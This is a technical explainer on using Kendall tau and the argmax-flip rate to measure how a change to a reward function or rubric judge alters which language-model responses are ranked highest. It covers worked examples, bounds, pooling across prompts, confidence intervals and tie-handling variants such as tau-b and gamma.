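# Kendall tau and argmax-flip rate: measuring how far a reward change alters which response is preferred

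## What the two measures are and how to compute them

Kendall tau and the argmax-flip rate measure how much the order of the same items differs between two sets of scores. Developers of language models can use them to check whether a change to a reward function, the rule that scores a model's responses during training or selection, alters how it ranks those responses. The change might be a reworded grading rubric, a scoring model retrained on new data or a fix for a loophole. Tau compares the two full orderings, while the argmax-flip rate is the share of cases in which the top-ranked response changes.

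Both measures require only a fixed set of responses, scored before and after the reward change. They don't require knowing which response is best, but benchmarks for reward models do. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), for example, describes RewardBench as testing whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt in the order that people prefer. Two reward functions can do equally well on such a test while making mistakes on different pairs of responses, so an unchanged benchmark score is only weak evidence that the ranking stayed the same. Tau and the flip rate measure the change in ranking directly, but they don't show whether the new ranking is better.

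### Rewards, policies and what people do with scores

A reward function takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. It can be a program that runs unit tests on code, or a language model that marks an answer against a rubric. Often it is a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to predict which responses people would prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives, which stand in for preferences that are hard to specify by hand.

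Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model. It puts the probability that a person prefers response 2 to response 1 at σ(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, not their absolute level, and this will matter for pooling.

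The language model that produces the responses is the policy. The simplest way to improve its output with a reward is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt, score them all and return the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In the form that Eisenstein and colleagues give, training maximises

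expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Best-of-n uses only the top-ranked response, so if a developer applies it to the same candidates on which the flip rate was 10%, 10% of the outputs will change. Reinforcement learning also trains on many responses that are far from the best, so the order further down the ranking matters too. Training is also affected by the sizes of the differences between scores, which neither measure records.

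### Definitions

A scenario is one prompt or situation together with a fixed set of n candidate responses. The old and new rewards each score all n responses. For now, we assume that no two responses get equal scores from the same reward, because ties require a corrected version of tau and a rule for shared first places.

The n responses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs: 6 pairs for four responses, 120 for sixteen. A pair is concordant if both rewards put the same response of the two ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. Write C for the number of concordant pairs and D for the number of discordant ones. Then

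tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Maurice Kendall introduced the coefficient in 1938. Gustav Fechner had proposed a similar measure for time series in 1897.

Every pair is either concordant or discordant, so the formula can also start from the disagreements alone:

tau = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1))

*The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Abdi, 2007) builds the coefficient from the number of pairs on which two orders differ. Every discordant pair therefore lowers tau by the same amount, wherever it sits in the ranking. D, the number of discordant pairs, is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns the old order into the new one. Some software returns D, or D divided by the number of pairs, under the name "Kendall tau distance". This distance is 0 for identical orders, where tau is 1, and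 the two are easy to confuse in a results file.

Tau is often easier to explain in terms of probability. Abdi notes that, for a pair of items picked at random, tau is the probability that the two orders agree on the pair minus the probability that they differ. Since those probabilities sum to 1, a random pair keeps its order with probability (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.8 therefore means that 90% of pairs keep their order, and a tau of 0.5 means that 75% do.

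The argmax-flip rate is the fraction of scenarios in which the old and new rewards have different argmaxes. A reward's argmax in a scenario is the response with the highest score.

Tau is also computed for each scenario and then averaged. A plain average gives every scenario the same weight, even if one has sixteen candidates and another has four. The average can still be read in terms of probability, provided the random pair is drawn by first picking a scenario at random and then a random pair within it.

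### Other names for the flip rate

"Argmax-flip rate" does not appear to be an established term. Papers report the same quantity, or 1 minus it, under other names, such as "top-1 flips" and "top-1 agreement". Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses "top-1 accuracy" for the share of prompts on which a language-model judge and a set of reference labels pick the same response, and connects it with the "probability of correct selection" from older statistical work. *GenRubric* (2026), which compares machine-generated grading rubrics with expert ones, reports "Top-1 Consistency" beside a version of Kendall tau. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, uses "disagreement at position 1" for rankings of models rather than responses. When there are no ties, each of these measures equals the flip rate or 1 minus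 it, but they treat ties differently.

An argmax flip involves two rewards and one fixed set of responses, but "flip rate" alone is ambiguous. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) use it for the rate at which a model abandons an answer after a user pushes back. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) has a "per-item flip rate" for verdicts that change when the same judge compares the same two models again.

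### Three scenarios worked by hand

In this example, four responses, A to D, score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 under the old reward. To keep the arithmetic short, the three scenarios use the same old scores and differ only in the new reward.

| | A | B | C | D | Order | Discordant pairs | Tau | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward, all scenarios | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A, B, C, D | | | |
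| New reward, scenario 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B, A, C, D | AB | 2/3 | yes |
| New reward, scenario 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | A, D, C, B | BC, BD, CD | 0 | no |
| New reward, scenario 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | A, B, C, D | none | 1 | no |

In scenario 1, the new reward swaps A and B and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 2/3. The top response changes from A to B, which counts as a flip.

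Scenario 2 keeps A on top, so there is no argmax flip, but it reverses the order of B, C and D. The three pairs that contain A are concordant and the other three are discordant. Tau is therefore (3 − 3)/6 = 0, the value that two unrelated orders would give on average.

In scenario 3 the new reward doubles every score. All six pairs keep their order, tau is 1 and A stays first.

The mean tau is (2/3 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.56, and the flip rate is 1/3. Of the 18 pairs, 14 (78%) keep their order, which matches the probability computed from the mean tau, (1 + 0.56)/2 = 0.78.

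The two measures can disagree about a scenario, which the averages don't show. Best-of-4 would return a different response only in scenario 1, where tau is fairly high at 2/3. In scenario 2, tau is 0, but best-of-4 would return the same response as before. Someone who read only the scenarios with the lowest tau would read scenario 2 and might miss scenario 1, so keeping both values for each scenario alongside the averages is useful.

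The change in scenario 2 also matters, even though A stays on top. D rises from last place to second. If the candidate set had not included A, the top response would have changed from B to D, and the scenario would have counted as a flip. The flip result therefore depends on which candidates are compared.

### How far the two measures can part

The example was small, but the gap it exposes has exact limits, and they depend only on n.

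Start with a scenario that does flip. The old top response has lost first place to another one, so that pair must be discordant. No other pair has to be. The highest tau that a flipped scenario can have is therefore the tau for a single discordant pair,

1 − 4/(n(n − 1))

and a swap of the top two responses attains it. With four responses that is 0.67. With sixteen it is 0.98, which most readers would take to mean that nothing had happened.

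Now take a scenario without a flip. The top response still beats the n − 1 others, so those n − 1 pairs are concordant whatever else changes. The remaining (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs can all be discordant, and they are if the new reward reverses everything below the top. Subtract the second number from the first, divide by n(n − 1)/2, and the factor n − 1 cancels:

tau = (2 − (n − 2))/n = (4 − n)/n

For four responses, this gives a tau of 0, as in scenario 2. For sixteen, it gives −0.75, which means that seven of every eight pairs have changed order, but best-of-16 would still return the same response.

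A flip rate should also be reported with the rate expected by chance, which depends on the number of responses, n. If the new ranking is unrelated to the old one, each response is equally likely to rank first. The old winner then stays first with probability 1/n, so the expected flip rate is 1 − 1/n. Tau averages 0 in that case for every n.

| Responses per scenario | Tau after swapping only the top two | Tau after reversing all below the top | Flip rate for unrelated rankings |
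|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 (nothing to reverse) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.93 | −0.50 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.98 | −0.75 | 0.94 |

With only two responses, the two measures give the same information. Tau is −1 if the preference flips and 1 otherwise, so the mean tau is 1 minus twice the flip rate. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so there is no reason to report both measures on them. With three or more responses, the flip rate no longer determines the mean tau.

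The limits for single scenarios also yield a limit for the averages. If all scenarios have n responses, each flipped one lowers the mean tau by at least its share of 4/(n(n − 1)), which gives

flip rate ≤ (1 − mean tau) × n(n − 1)/4

For four responses, this bound is useful because a mean tau of 0.9 guarantees a flip rate of at most 30%. For sixteen, a mean tau of 0.99 still allows flips in 60% of scenarios, and at 0.98 the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. A low mean tau does little to guarantee a high flip rate. With four or more responses, the mean tau can be 0 without any flips.

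The same arithmetic applies when comparing a judge with reference labels instead of an old reward with a new one. Landesberg compared a GPT-5 judge's scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare model responses, using four candidate responses per prompt. The judge's top choice matched the labels on 31.6% of prompts, which gives a flip rate of 68.4%, compared with the 75% expected from unrelated rankings. The judge's scores had many ties, which Landesberg broke at random, and this raised the flip rate. The mean tau within prompts, corrected for ties, was 0.26. The tau and the flip rate come from the same scores, even though they seem to differ in severity.

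The extreme cases above are constructed. Where an actual change falls between them depends a good deal on how close together the scores are. *STRABLE* bounds how large two benchmarks that rank the same models from noisy scores must be before their rankings agree. The required size grows with 1/Δ₁² for agreement on first place, where Δ₁ is the margin between the best and second-best models, and with 1/Δ² for agreement on the whole order, where Δ is the smallest margin between any two models. Since Δ cannot exceed Δ₁, by these bounds agreement on first place never requires a larger benchmark than agreement on the whole order. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and the closest pair differs by 0.02, the size needed for first place is one twenty-fifth of the size needed for the whole order.

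Small, random changes to the scores reorder the most closely scored pairs of responses first. This lowers tau wherever those pairs are in the ranking, but it raises the flip rate only if the closest pair is the top two or the changes are large enough to overcome the gap at the top. Tau is therefore low and flips are rare when one response clearly outscores many mediocre ones with nearly equal scores. When two good responses are nearly tied for first and the rest are well spaced, tau stays high but flips are common.

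Weighted versions of Kendall tau fall between plain tau and the flip rate. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) uses one in which an item's weight is 1 divided by the square of its rank, because common rank correlations give the top and the bottom of a list equal weight. Other weights in the same scheme count only the top three items or only the first. A weighted tau is a reasonable single number for someone who cares mostly about the top, but it can't be read simply as a share of pairs or a share of scenarios, and different weights give different values for the same scores. Reporting plain tau and the flip rate side by side avoids having to choose weights.

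### Changes that leave both measures where they are

Tau is 1 and there is no flip whenever the new reward in a scenario is a strictly increasing function of the old one, as in Scenario 3. Such a function always gives a higher output for a higher input, so if one response outscored another before, it still does. Every pair is therefore concordant, and the same response stays on top. Examples include doubling the scores, adding a constant, squaring scores that are all positive, and applying the logistic function. The function can differ between scenarios. A new reward that doubles the scores for one prompt and subtracts 40 from the scores for the next still has a mean tau of 1 and a flip rate of 0.

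More generally, applying a strictly increasing transformation to either reward, or to both, leaves tau and the flip rate unchanged. For tau this is a standard property, stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* article. A reward model that produces scores between −20 and 15 can therefore be compared with a replacement that produces scores between 0 and 1 without rescaling either.

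The rule needs the word "strictly" because a function that is not strictly increasing can create ties. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns both 0.9 and 0.8 into 1. The new score must also depend only on the old score. A length penalty breaks this condition, and it can move the shorter of two responses with nearly equal scores ahead of the longer one. Both measures can detect this change in ranking.

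Best-of-n also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this in a proof that replaces each response's reward with its quantile among all the responses the starting policy might produce, with ties broken at random. This keeps the responses in the same order, so the same response wins.

Some reward changes that preserve the order of the scores still affect training with a KL penalty. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt raises the expected reward for that prompt by the same amount under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Scenario 3 would therefore still affect training, even though it has a perfect tau and no flip.

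*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on evaluating translation metrics, argues that tau treats a small preference between two translations as equal to a large one, so trivial reversals between near-identical translations can distort the result. Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits two sets of numbers, takes account of size, but one extreme value can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding a single far-off point to a noisy set of scores brings Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while tau is 0.82.

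### Why each scenario gets its own tau

A single tau computed over the pooled responses from all scenarios differs from the average of the per-scenario taus because it also compares responses from different scenarios.

Computing tau on responses pooled across prompts can make a complete reversal of preferences look like mild agreement. For example, suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt have two responses each. The old reward gives the easy prompt's responses 0.9 and 0.8, and the hard prompt's responses 0.3 and 0.2. The new reward swaps the scores within each prompt, so tau is −1 for each prompt and the flip rate is 1. Pooling the four responses gives six pairs. The two pairs within prompts reverse, but the four pairs across prompts keep their order because the easy prompt's responses score higher under both rewards. Pooled tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or +0.33.

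Pooling can also understate agreement. Suppose the new reward adds 1 to the old scores of both responses to the hard prompt and leaves the other scores unchanged. The ranking within each prompt stays the same, so the mean tau is 1 and there are no flips. In the pooled list, however, the four mixed pairs reverse, and pooled tau is −0.33.

The share of mixed pairs rises quickly as a test set grows. With m scenarios of n responses each, the share of pooled pairs that lie within one scenario is (n − 1)/(mn − 1). For 1,000 scenarios of four responses, that is less than 0.1%. The pooled figure therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between responses to different scenarios, such as a poem and a tax calculation. Neither best-of-n nor a human rater choosing between two answers makes such comparisons.

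Pooled tau has a further problem for reward models trained on pairs, because this training doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry objective is unchanged if you add a constant to the rewards that depends only on the prompt. Two training runs on the same data can therefore settle on different constants for the same prompt, and pooled tau would count that difference as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking, for example, the median score, which is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary offset. They therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

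Landesberg measured the size of this distortion in practice, using ordinary correlation rather than tau. Across all prompts and responses, the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47. After Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tend to get good responses, which is of little use in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg adds that overall figures can still be appropriate for comparing whole models across many prompts.

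Machine translation researchers faced the same choice earlier. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish "no-grouping", which computes a single correlation over all translations, from "group-by-item", which computes one correlation for each source sentence and averages them. The yearly shared task on translation metrics at the Workshop on Machine Translation historically grouped by item, switched to no grouping in 2021, and in 2022 reported both, along with a third option, grouping by system. Tau values from different years are comparable only if the grouping matches, and the same applies to any published figure about rewards.

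Pooling is the right choice only when the decision itself compares responses to different prompts, as when a developer scores a large dataset and keeps the best 30% for further training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied this case with six open reward models and 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They subtracted from each score the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. This average is constant for each prompt, so tau within prompts is 1 and the flip rate is 0 by construction. Yet the subtraction changed between 23% and 50% of the 454 selected responses, depending on the model, and lowered the selected set's mean helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the worst-affected model, half the set changed, and the new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

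A second experiment in *Poolwise* shows that a reward model can rank responses better within prompts and still select lower-rated responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without the target ordered 76.1% of pairs within prompts correctly, against 75.3% for the version with it, but the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower. So a developer who uses a reward as a filter should compare the sets of responses that the old and new rewards select, in addition to computing tau and the flip rate.

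### Putting an interval around the numbers

Three scenarios are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable estimate. The scenario is the natural unit for computing uncertainty because pairs within a scenario share responses, so moving one response in the ranking can change several pairs at once. Treating the 6,000 pairs from 1,000 four-response scenarios as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

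The standard error of a flip rate f measured on m independent scenarios is the square root of f(1 − f)/m. A rate of 1/3 on 500 scenarios has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so its 95% interval is roughly 4 points either way. The mean tau averages one value per scenario, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of m. Alternatively, one can bootstrap the interval by repeatedly drawing m scenarios at random with replacement and recomputing the mean tau. The middle 95% of the resulting means gives the interval. Landesberg resamples whole prompts 1,000 times to account for the dependence between responses to the same prompt. Using the same resampled sets for the flip rate keeps the two intervals comparable.

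Such an interval covers only variation from the choice of test scenarios. Some rewards, particularly language-model judges, give different scores when run twice on identical input, which produces a noise floor of flips even when the reward is unchanged.

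## Rubric rewards: what happens when responses tie

The definitions so far assumed that no reward gives two responses the same score, but rubric rewards often do. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "names the correct enzyme" or "stays under 200 words". A language-model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the sum of the points for those criteria. Two responses can meet different criteria and still get the same total.

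A rubric with 16 equally weighted criteria allows only 17 possible totals. If six responses were each given one of those totals at random, with every total equally likely, 63% of scenarios would contain at least one tie. Responses to the same prompt usually resemble each other, so ties are likely to be more common than that.

### How often rubric scores tie

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how often two responses to the same prompt tie, meaning that they get equal rewards. For each prompt, they drew groups of 2 to 32 responses from a set of 48, using GPT-5.5's yes-or-no verdict on every criterion. The table gives the percentage of pairs within a group that tie, first under ordinary rubric points and then under a reward they designed to separate more responses.

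| Dataset and reward | 2 responses | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, rubric points | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Medical, item response reward | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Science, rubric points | 21.0 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Science, item response reward | 19.5 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 19.0 |

The share of tied pairs barely changes with group size because a random pair from a random group is a random pair from the 48 responses. The number of tied pairs does grow. On Science, it rises from about 6 out of 28 in a group of 8 to about 102 out of 496 in a group of 32. These figures don't show how many of the ties are for first place, the ones that matter for the flip rate.

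Tie rates vary much more across datasets than across group sizes. In a separate test by Yazdani and colleagues, rubric points tied for 2.5% of pairs on Medical, 13.3% on Science and 60.2% on a third dataset, RaR Science. A likely cause is that many criteria get the same verdict for every response in a group, so they can't separate the responses. With Qwen3.5-4B producing the responses, this was true of 60.5% of criteria on Medical, 69.3% on Science and 80.5% on RaR Science.

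The alternative reward is based on item response theory, which is used to score many exams. It estimates how hard each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, then finds the quality level that best explains a response's pattern of verdicts. Passing a hard criterion can therefore count for more than passing an easy one. A simplified version, which assumes that all criteria separate responses equally sharply, gave different scores to 83.3% of the pairs with equal pass counts on Medical and 39.3% on Science. It did not reverse the order of any pair with unequal counts. Responses with identical verdicts on every criterion stay tied under any formula that uses only the verdicts.

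Switching from pass counts to this simplified reward breaks ties without reversing any preference. The version of Kendall tau the developer uses determines whether the broken ties count as a change in ranking.

### Tau-a, tau-b and gamma

With ties, a pair can be concordant, discordant, tied under the old reward only, tied under the new reward only, or tied under both. Write C, D, T_old, T_new and T_both for the five counts. Three common coefficients share the numerator C − D and differ in what they divide it by:

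tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + T_old + T_new + T_both)

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_old) × (C + D + T_new))

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau-a is the formula from the previous section, which divides by all pairs, including tied ones. Every tie moves it towards 0, so a reward that ties any pair gets a tau-a below 1 even when compared with itself.

Tau-b corrects for this by dividing by the geometric mean of the number of pairs the old reward separates (C + D + T_new) and the number the new reward separates (C + D + T_old). A reward compared with itself therefore gets 1, as long as it separates at least one pair. The Python library SciPy returns tau-b by default.

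Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores ties and uses only the pairs that both rewards separate.

Suppose four responses, W, X, Y and Z, score 3, 3, 2 and 1 under the old reward and 3, 2, 2 and 1 under the new one.

| Pair | Old scores | New scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | tied under old only |
| W, Y | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | concordant |
| W, Z | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | concordant |
| X, Y | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | tied under new only |
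| X, Z | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | concordant |
| Y, Z | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | concordant |

Four pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and each reward ties one pair that the other separates. Tau-a is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Tau-b is 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.80, and gamma is 4/4, or 1.00.

The three values differ only because of ties. Gamma is 1 because no preference reversed. Tau-a and tau-b are lower because the reward change broke one tie and created another. Without ties, (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs that keep their order. With ties, the same formula applied to tau-a counts each tied pair as half kept, which here gives (4 + 1)/6, or 83%. Applied to gamma, it gives the share that keep their order among the pairs that both rewards separate. Tau-b has no similarly simple interpretation.

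Gamma can hide a large loss of information. If the old scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the new ones are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the new reward no longer distinguishes the last three responses. Gamma is still 1, while tau-b is 0.71 and tau-a is 0.50. For a reward change, tau-b is a sensible default, but it should be reported with the counts of one-sided ties. Otherwise a reader can't tell a few reversals from many broken ties.

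### Which response is on top when two share first place

This problem is worse for the flip rate. In the example, W and X tie for first under the old reward, and W alone is first under the new one. Whether this counts as a flip depends on the tie-breaking rule.

| Rule | Old top response | New top response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the list | W | W | no flip |
| Last in the list | X | W | flip |
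| Random choice | W or X | W | half a flip on average |
| Sets, flip if they share no response | W and X | W | no flip |
| Sets, flip if they differ at all | W and X | W | flip |

Code often breaks ties by a rule that nobody chose. NumPy's argmax returns the first of several equal maxima. If a script instead sorts the scores in ascending order with a stable sort and takes the last item, it gets the last of the tied maxima. Two scripts can therefore produce different flip rates from the same file.

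Breaking ties by list position is also risky when the order of the list is related to preference. If a dataset always stores the human-preferred response first, and ties go to the first response, a reward that gives every response the same score will appear to pick the preferred response every time.

Random choice avoids this, but it can create flips even when the reward has not changed. If a responses share the top score under the old reward, b share it under the new one and s are in both groups, separate random draws pick different responses with probability 1 − s/(ab), which is 1/2 for an unchanged reward with two responses tied for first. Shuffling the responses once per scenario and using that order to break ties under both rewards makes the flip probability 1 − s/(a + b − s), which is 0 when the two top groups are identical. In the example, separate draws and a shared order both give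 1/2.

If the same fixed order breaks ties under both rewards, the flip rate always falls between the rates from the two set-based rules. Every rule counts a flip when the top groups share no response, and a shared order counts none when the groups are identical. A wide gap between the two set-based rates means that much of the result depends on how ties are handled. If the flip rate is meant to predict how many best-of-n outputs will change, the right rule is the one the deployed selector uses.

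### Fixed judge scores, different rewards

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a test of how much ties matter in practice. They kept the judge's scores fixed and changed only the transformation applied before averaging. For each criterion, the score was the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive score means the judge considers the criterion met.

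The study compared five rewards. The raw version averages the scores as they are, and the binary version first turns each into 1 or 0. The probability version applies the logistic function, which gives the judge's probability of "yes". RLVR², an earlier method, compares the responses on each criterion, records wins, ties and losses, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Dual-center clipping, which the study proposes, splits all scores in a scenario into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer one.

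The judges were Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The first dataset, PointRubric, has ground-truth labels for every criterion. The second, RubricHub-6, has 565 prompts, each with 16 criteria and six responses from GPT-6 Astra. Its labels come from another model's review rather than from people. The true ranking orders responses by how many criteria they satisfy according to the labels.

Each cell below gives two percentages. "Exact" is the share of scenarios in which the reward correctly orders every pair of responses with different true ranks, so a single tie within such a pair makes the scenario a failure. "Top-1" is the share in which the highest-scoring response is one of the best by true rank.

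| Transformation (Exact / Top-1) | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3 / 87.1 | 14.9 / 72.2 | 84.9 / 96.2 | 37.0 / 91.0 |
| Binary | 31.4 / 68.1 | 2.3 / 54.1 | 62.8 / 95.0 | 17.2 / 87.5 |
| Probability | 74.6 / 89.9 | 13.5 / 71.7 | 85.1 / 96.6 | 36.1 / 90.6 |
| RLVR² | 66.0 / 85.2 | 13.8 / 68.5 | 84.7 / 95.9 | 38.8 / 91.3 |
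| Dual-center clipping | 77.2 / 90.2 | 16.1 / 73.6 | 85.4 / 97.4 | 42.1 / 92.7 |

Binary scoring does worst everywhere, and for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the published figures show that ties are a large part of the reason. The binary reward ordered 74.1% of pairs correctly and the probability reward 93.5%, but the probability reward corrected none of the pairs that the binary reward had in the wrong order. The whole gain must come from pairs that the binary reward tied, which make up at least 19% of the pairs that have a true order.

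Very small differences broke those ties. In the same setting, the logistic function put 94% of the scores above 0.98 or below 0.02. The probability reward is therefore almost a count of "yes" verdicts, and only the judge's remaining uncertainty separates responses with equal counts. Rounding the criterion scores to one decimal place would restore most of the ties.

Weighting the criteria unequally helped much less. Fan and colleagues learned a weight for each criterion from labelled data. On PointRubric's test split, this raised the binary reward's Exact score from 30.7% to 32.8% with Mistral-7B and from 56.8% to 62.0% with Qwen3.6-27B. Weights can break a tie between two responses that meet different criteria, but not between two that receive the same verdict on every criterion.

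Raw scores rarely tie, but they are more decisive on some criteria than others, so a decisive score on one criterion can outweigh less decisive scores on several. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's "reward gain" as its average score on responses that satisfy it minus its average score on those that don't. They split the reward difference between two responses into a part due to the number of criteria satisfied, a part due to unequal gains, and a residual. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better response, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Rescaling every criterion to the same gain lowered Exact from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the residuals of criteria with small gains.

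Clipping limits how far one criterion can dominate while keeping more detail than a yes-or-no count. Halving the width of the clipping interval moved the reward closer to binary scoring and cut Exact from 77.2% to 49.4% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric.

With Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, moving from raw to binary scores lowered Exact by 22 points but Top-1 by only 1. Most of the drop in Exact therefore came from changes in the order below first place, or from ties that barely affect Top-1. Top-1 gives fractional credit for ties. If several responses share the highest reward, the scenario counts for the fraction of them that are truly best. A three-way tie that includes one best response scores 1/3, which is also the average score from picking one of the three at random.

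Fractional credit suits a comparison with labels, but the score depends on which side is treated as the truth. In the example with W and X, if the old reward is the truth, the new reward earns full credit because its only top response, W, is one of the old reward's two best. If the new reward is the truth, the old reward earns half credit because only one of its two top responses is the best. A flip rate between an old and a new reward should not depend on this choice, so fractional credit is a poor rule for it.

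Top-1 is an accuracy score, so the difference between two rewards' Top-1 scores gives only a minimum for their flip rate. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, raw and binary scoring differ by 19 points in Top-1, so with random tie-breaking they must pick different responses in at least 19% of scenarios.

### When one reward ties every response

If the new reward gives every response in a scenario the same score, C and D are both 0 and so is one of the factors under tau-b's square root, which makes tau-b 0/0. Gamma is undefined in exactly the same scenarios, while tau-a is 0.

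When a reward ties every response in a scenario, software usually returns "not a number" for tau-b, and a script that skips missing values then leaves that scenario out of the mean. Suppose a new reward ties every response in 400 of 1,000 scenarios and has an average tau-b of 0.9 in the other 600. The script reports 0.9, although the new reward ranks no response above another in 40% of scenarios. Counting those scenarios as 0 gives a mean of 0.54.

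The missing scenarios tend to be the difficult ones, because rewards are most likely to tie responses that are close in quality, and the order of those responses is the hardest to preserve. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with Metric-X, a model that scores translations. They sorted its scores into a few equal-width buckets, and for many source sentences all the translations landed in the same bucket. The average tau-b rose substantially because the difficult sentences dropped out.

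The same problem can change which of two scorers looks better. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors in a translation, had an average tau-b of 0.281 against human ratings, compared with 0.270 for Metric-X. But MaTESe's average covered 773 source sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296, higher than MaTESe.

Counting undefined values as 0 keeps every scenario in the average, but it can be misleading. If both rewards tie every response, the ranking has not changed, but a 0 would make it look as if a ranking had been lost. Yazdani and colleagues split each rubric in half at random, compute tau between the two resulting rankings, and assign 0 to groups in which the halves are entirely tied. On RaR Science, tau averaged 0.124 for rubric points and 0.275 for the item response reward. Rubric points tie so many pairs on that dataset that part of this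 gap probably reflects groups without any ranking rather than groups with contradictory ones.

A clearer approach is to count separately the scenarios in which all responses tie under only the old reward, only the new reward, or both. Such ties also directly affect training. Group relative policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method, scores each response relative to its group's average, so a group with equal rewards contributes no reward signal.

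### The earlier dispute in machine translation

Machine translation researchers disagreed about how to count ties long before rubric rewards became common. The shared task at the Workshop on Machine Translation ranks automatic metrics, programs that score translations, by how well they agree with human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues list four versions of tau that the task used between 2010 and 2022. The 2010 version ignored ties in the human ratings and counted a metric's ties as errors. The 2013 version ignored both kinds of tie and has the same formula as gamma. The 2014 version included a metric's ties only in the denominator. The task returned to the 2010 version in 2017 and adopted tau-b in 2021.

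By 2022 the choice mattered a lot. Human raters gave equal scores to 53% of the English-German pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Some metrics gave finely graded decimal scores and almost never tied, while others, such as GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied most pairs. The table shows how four metrics ranked among 18 entries, including a baseline that ties everything.

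| Metric | Pairs it ties | Rank by tau-b | Rank by the 2010 version | Rank by accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Under the 2010 version, breaking MaTESe's ties at random raised its score from −0.459 to about 0.15, without adding any information about the translations.

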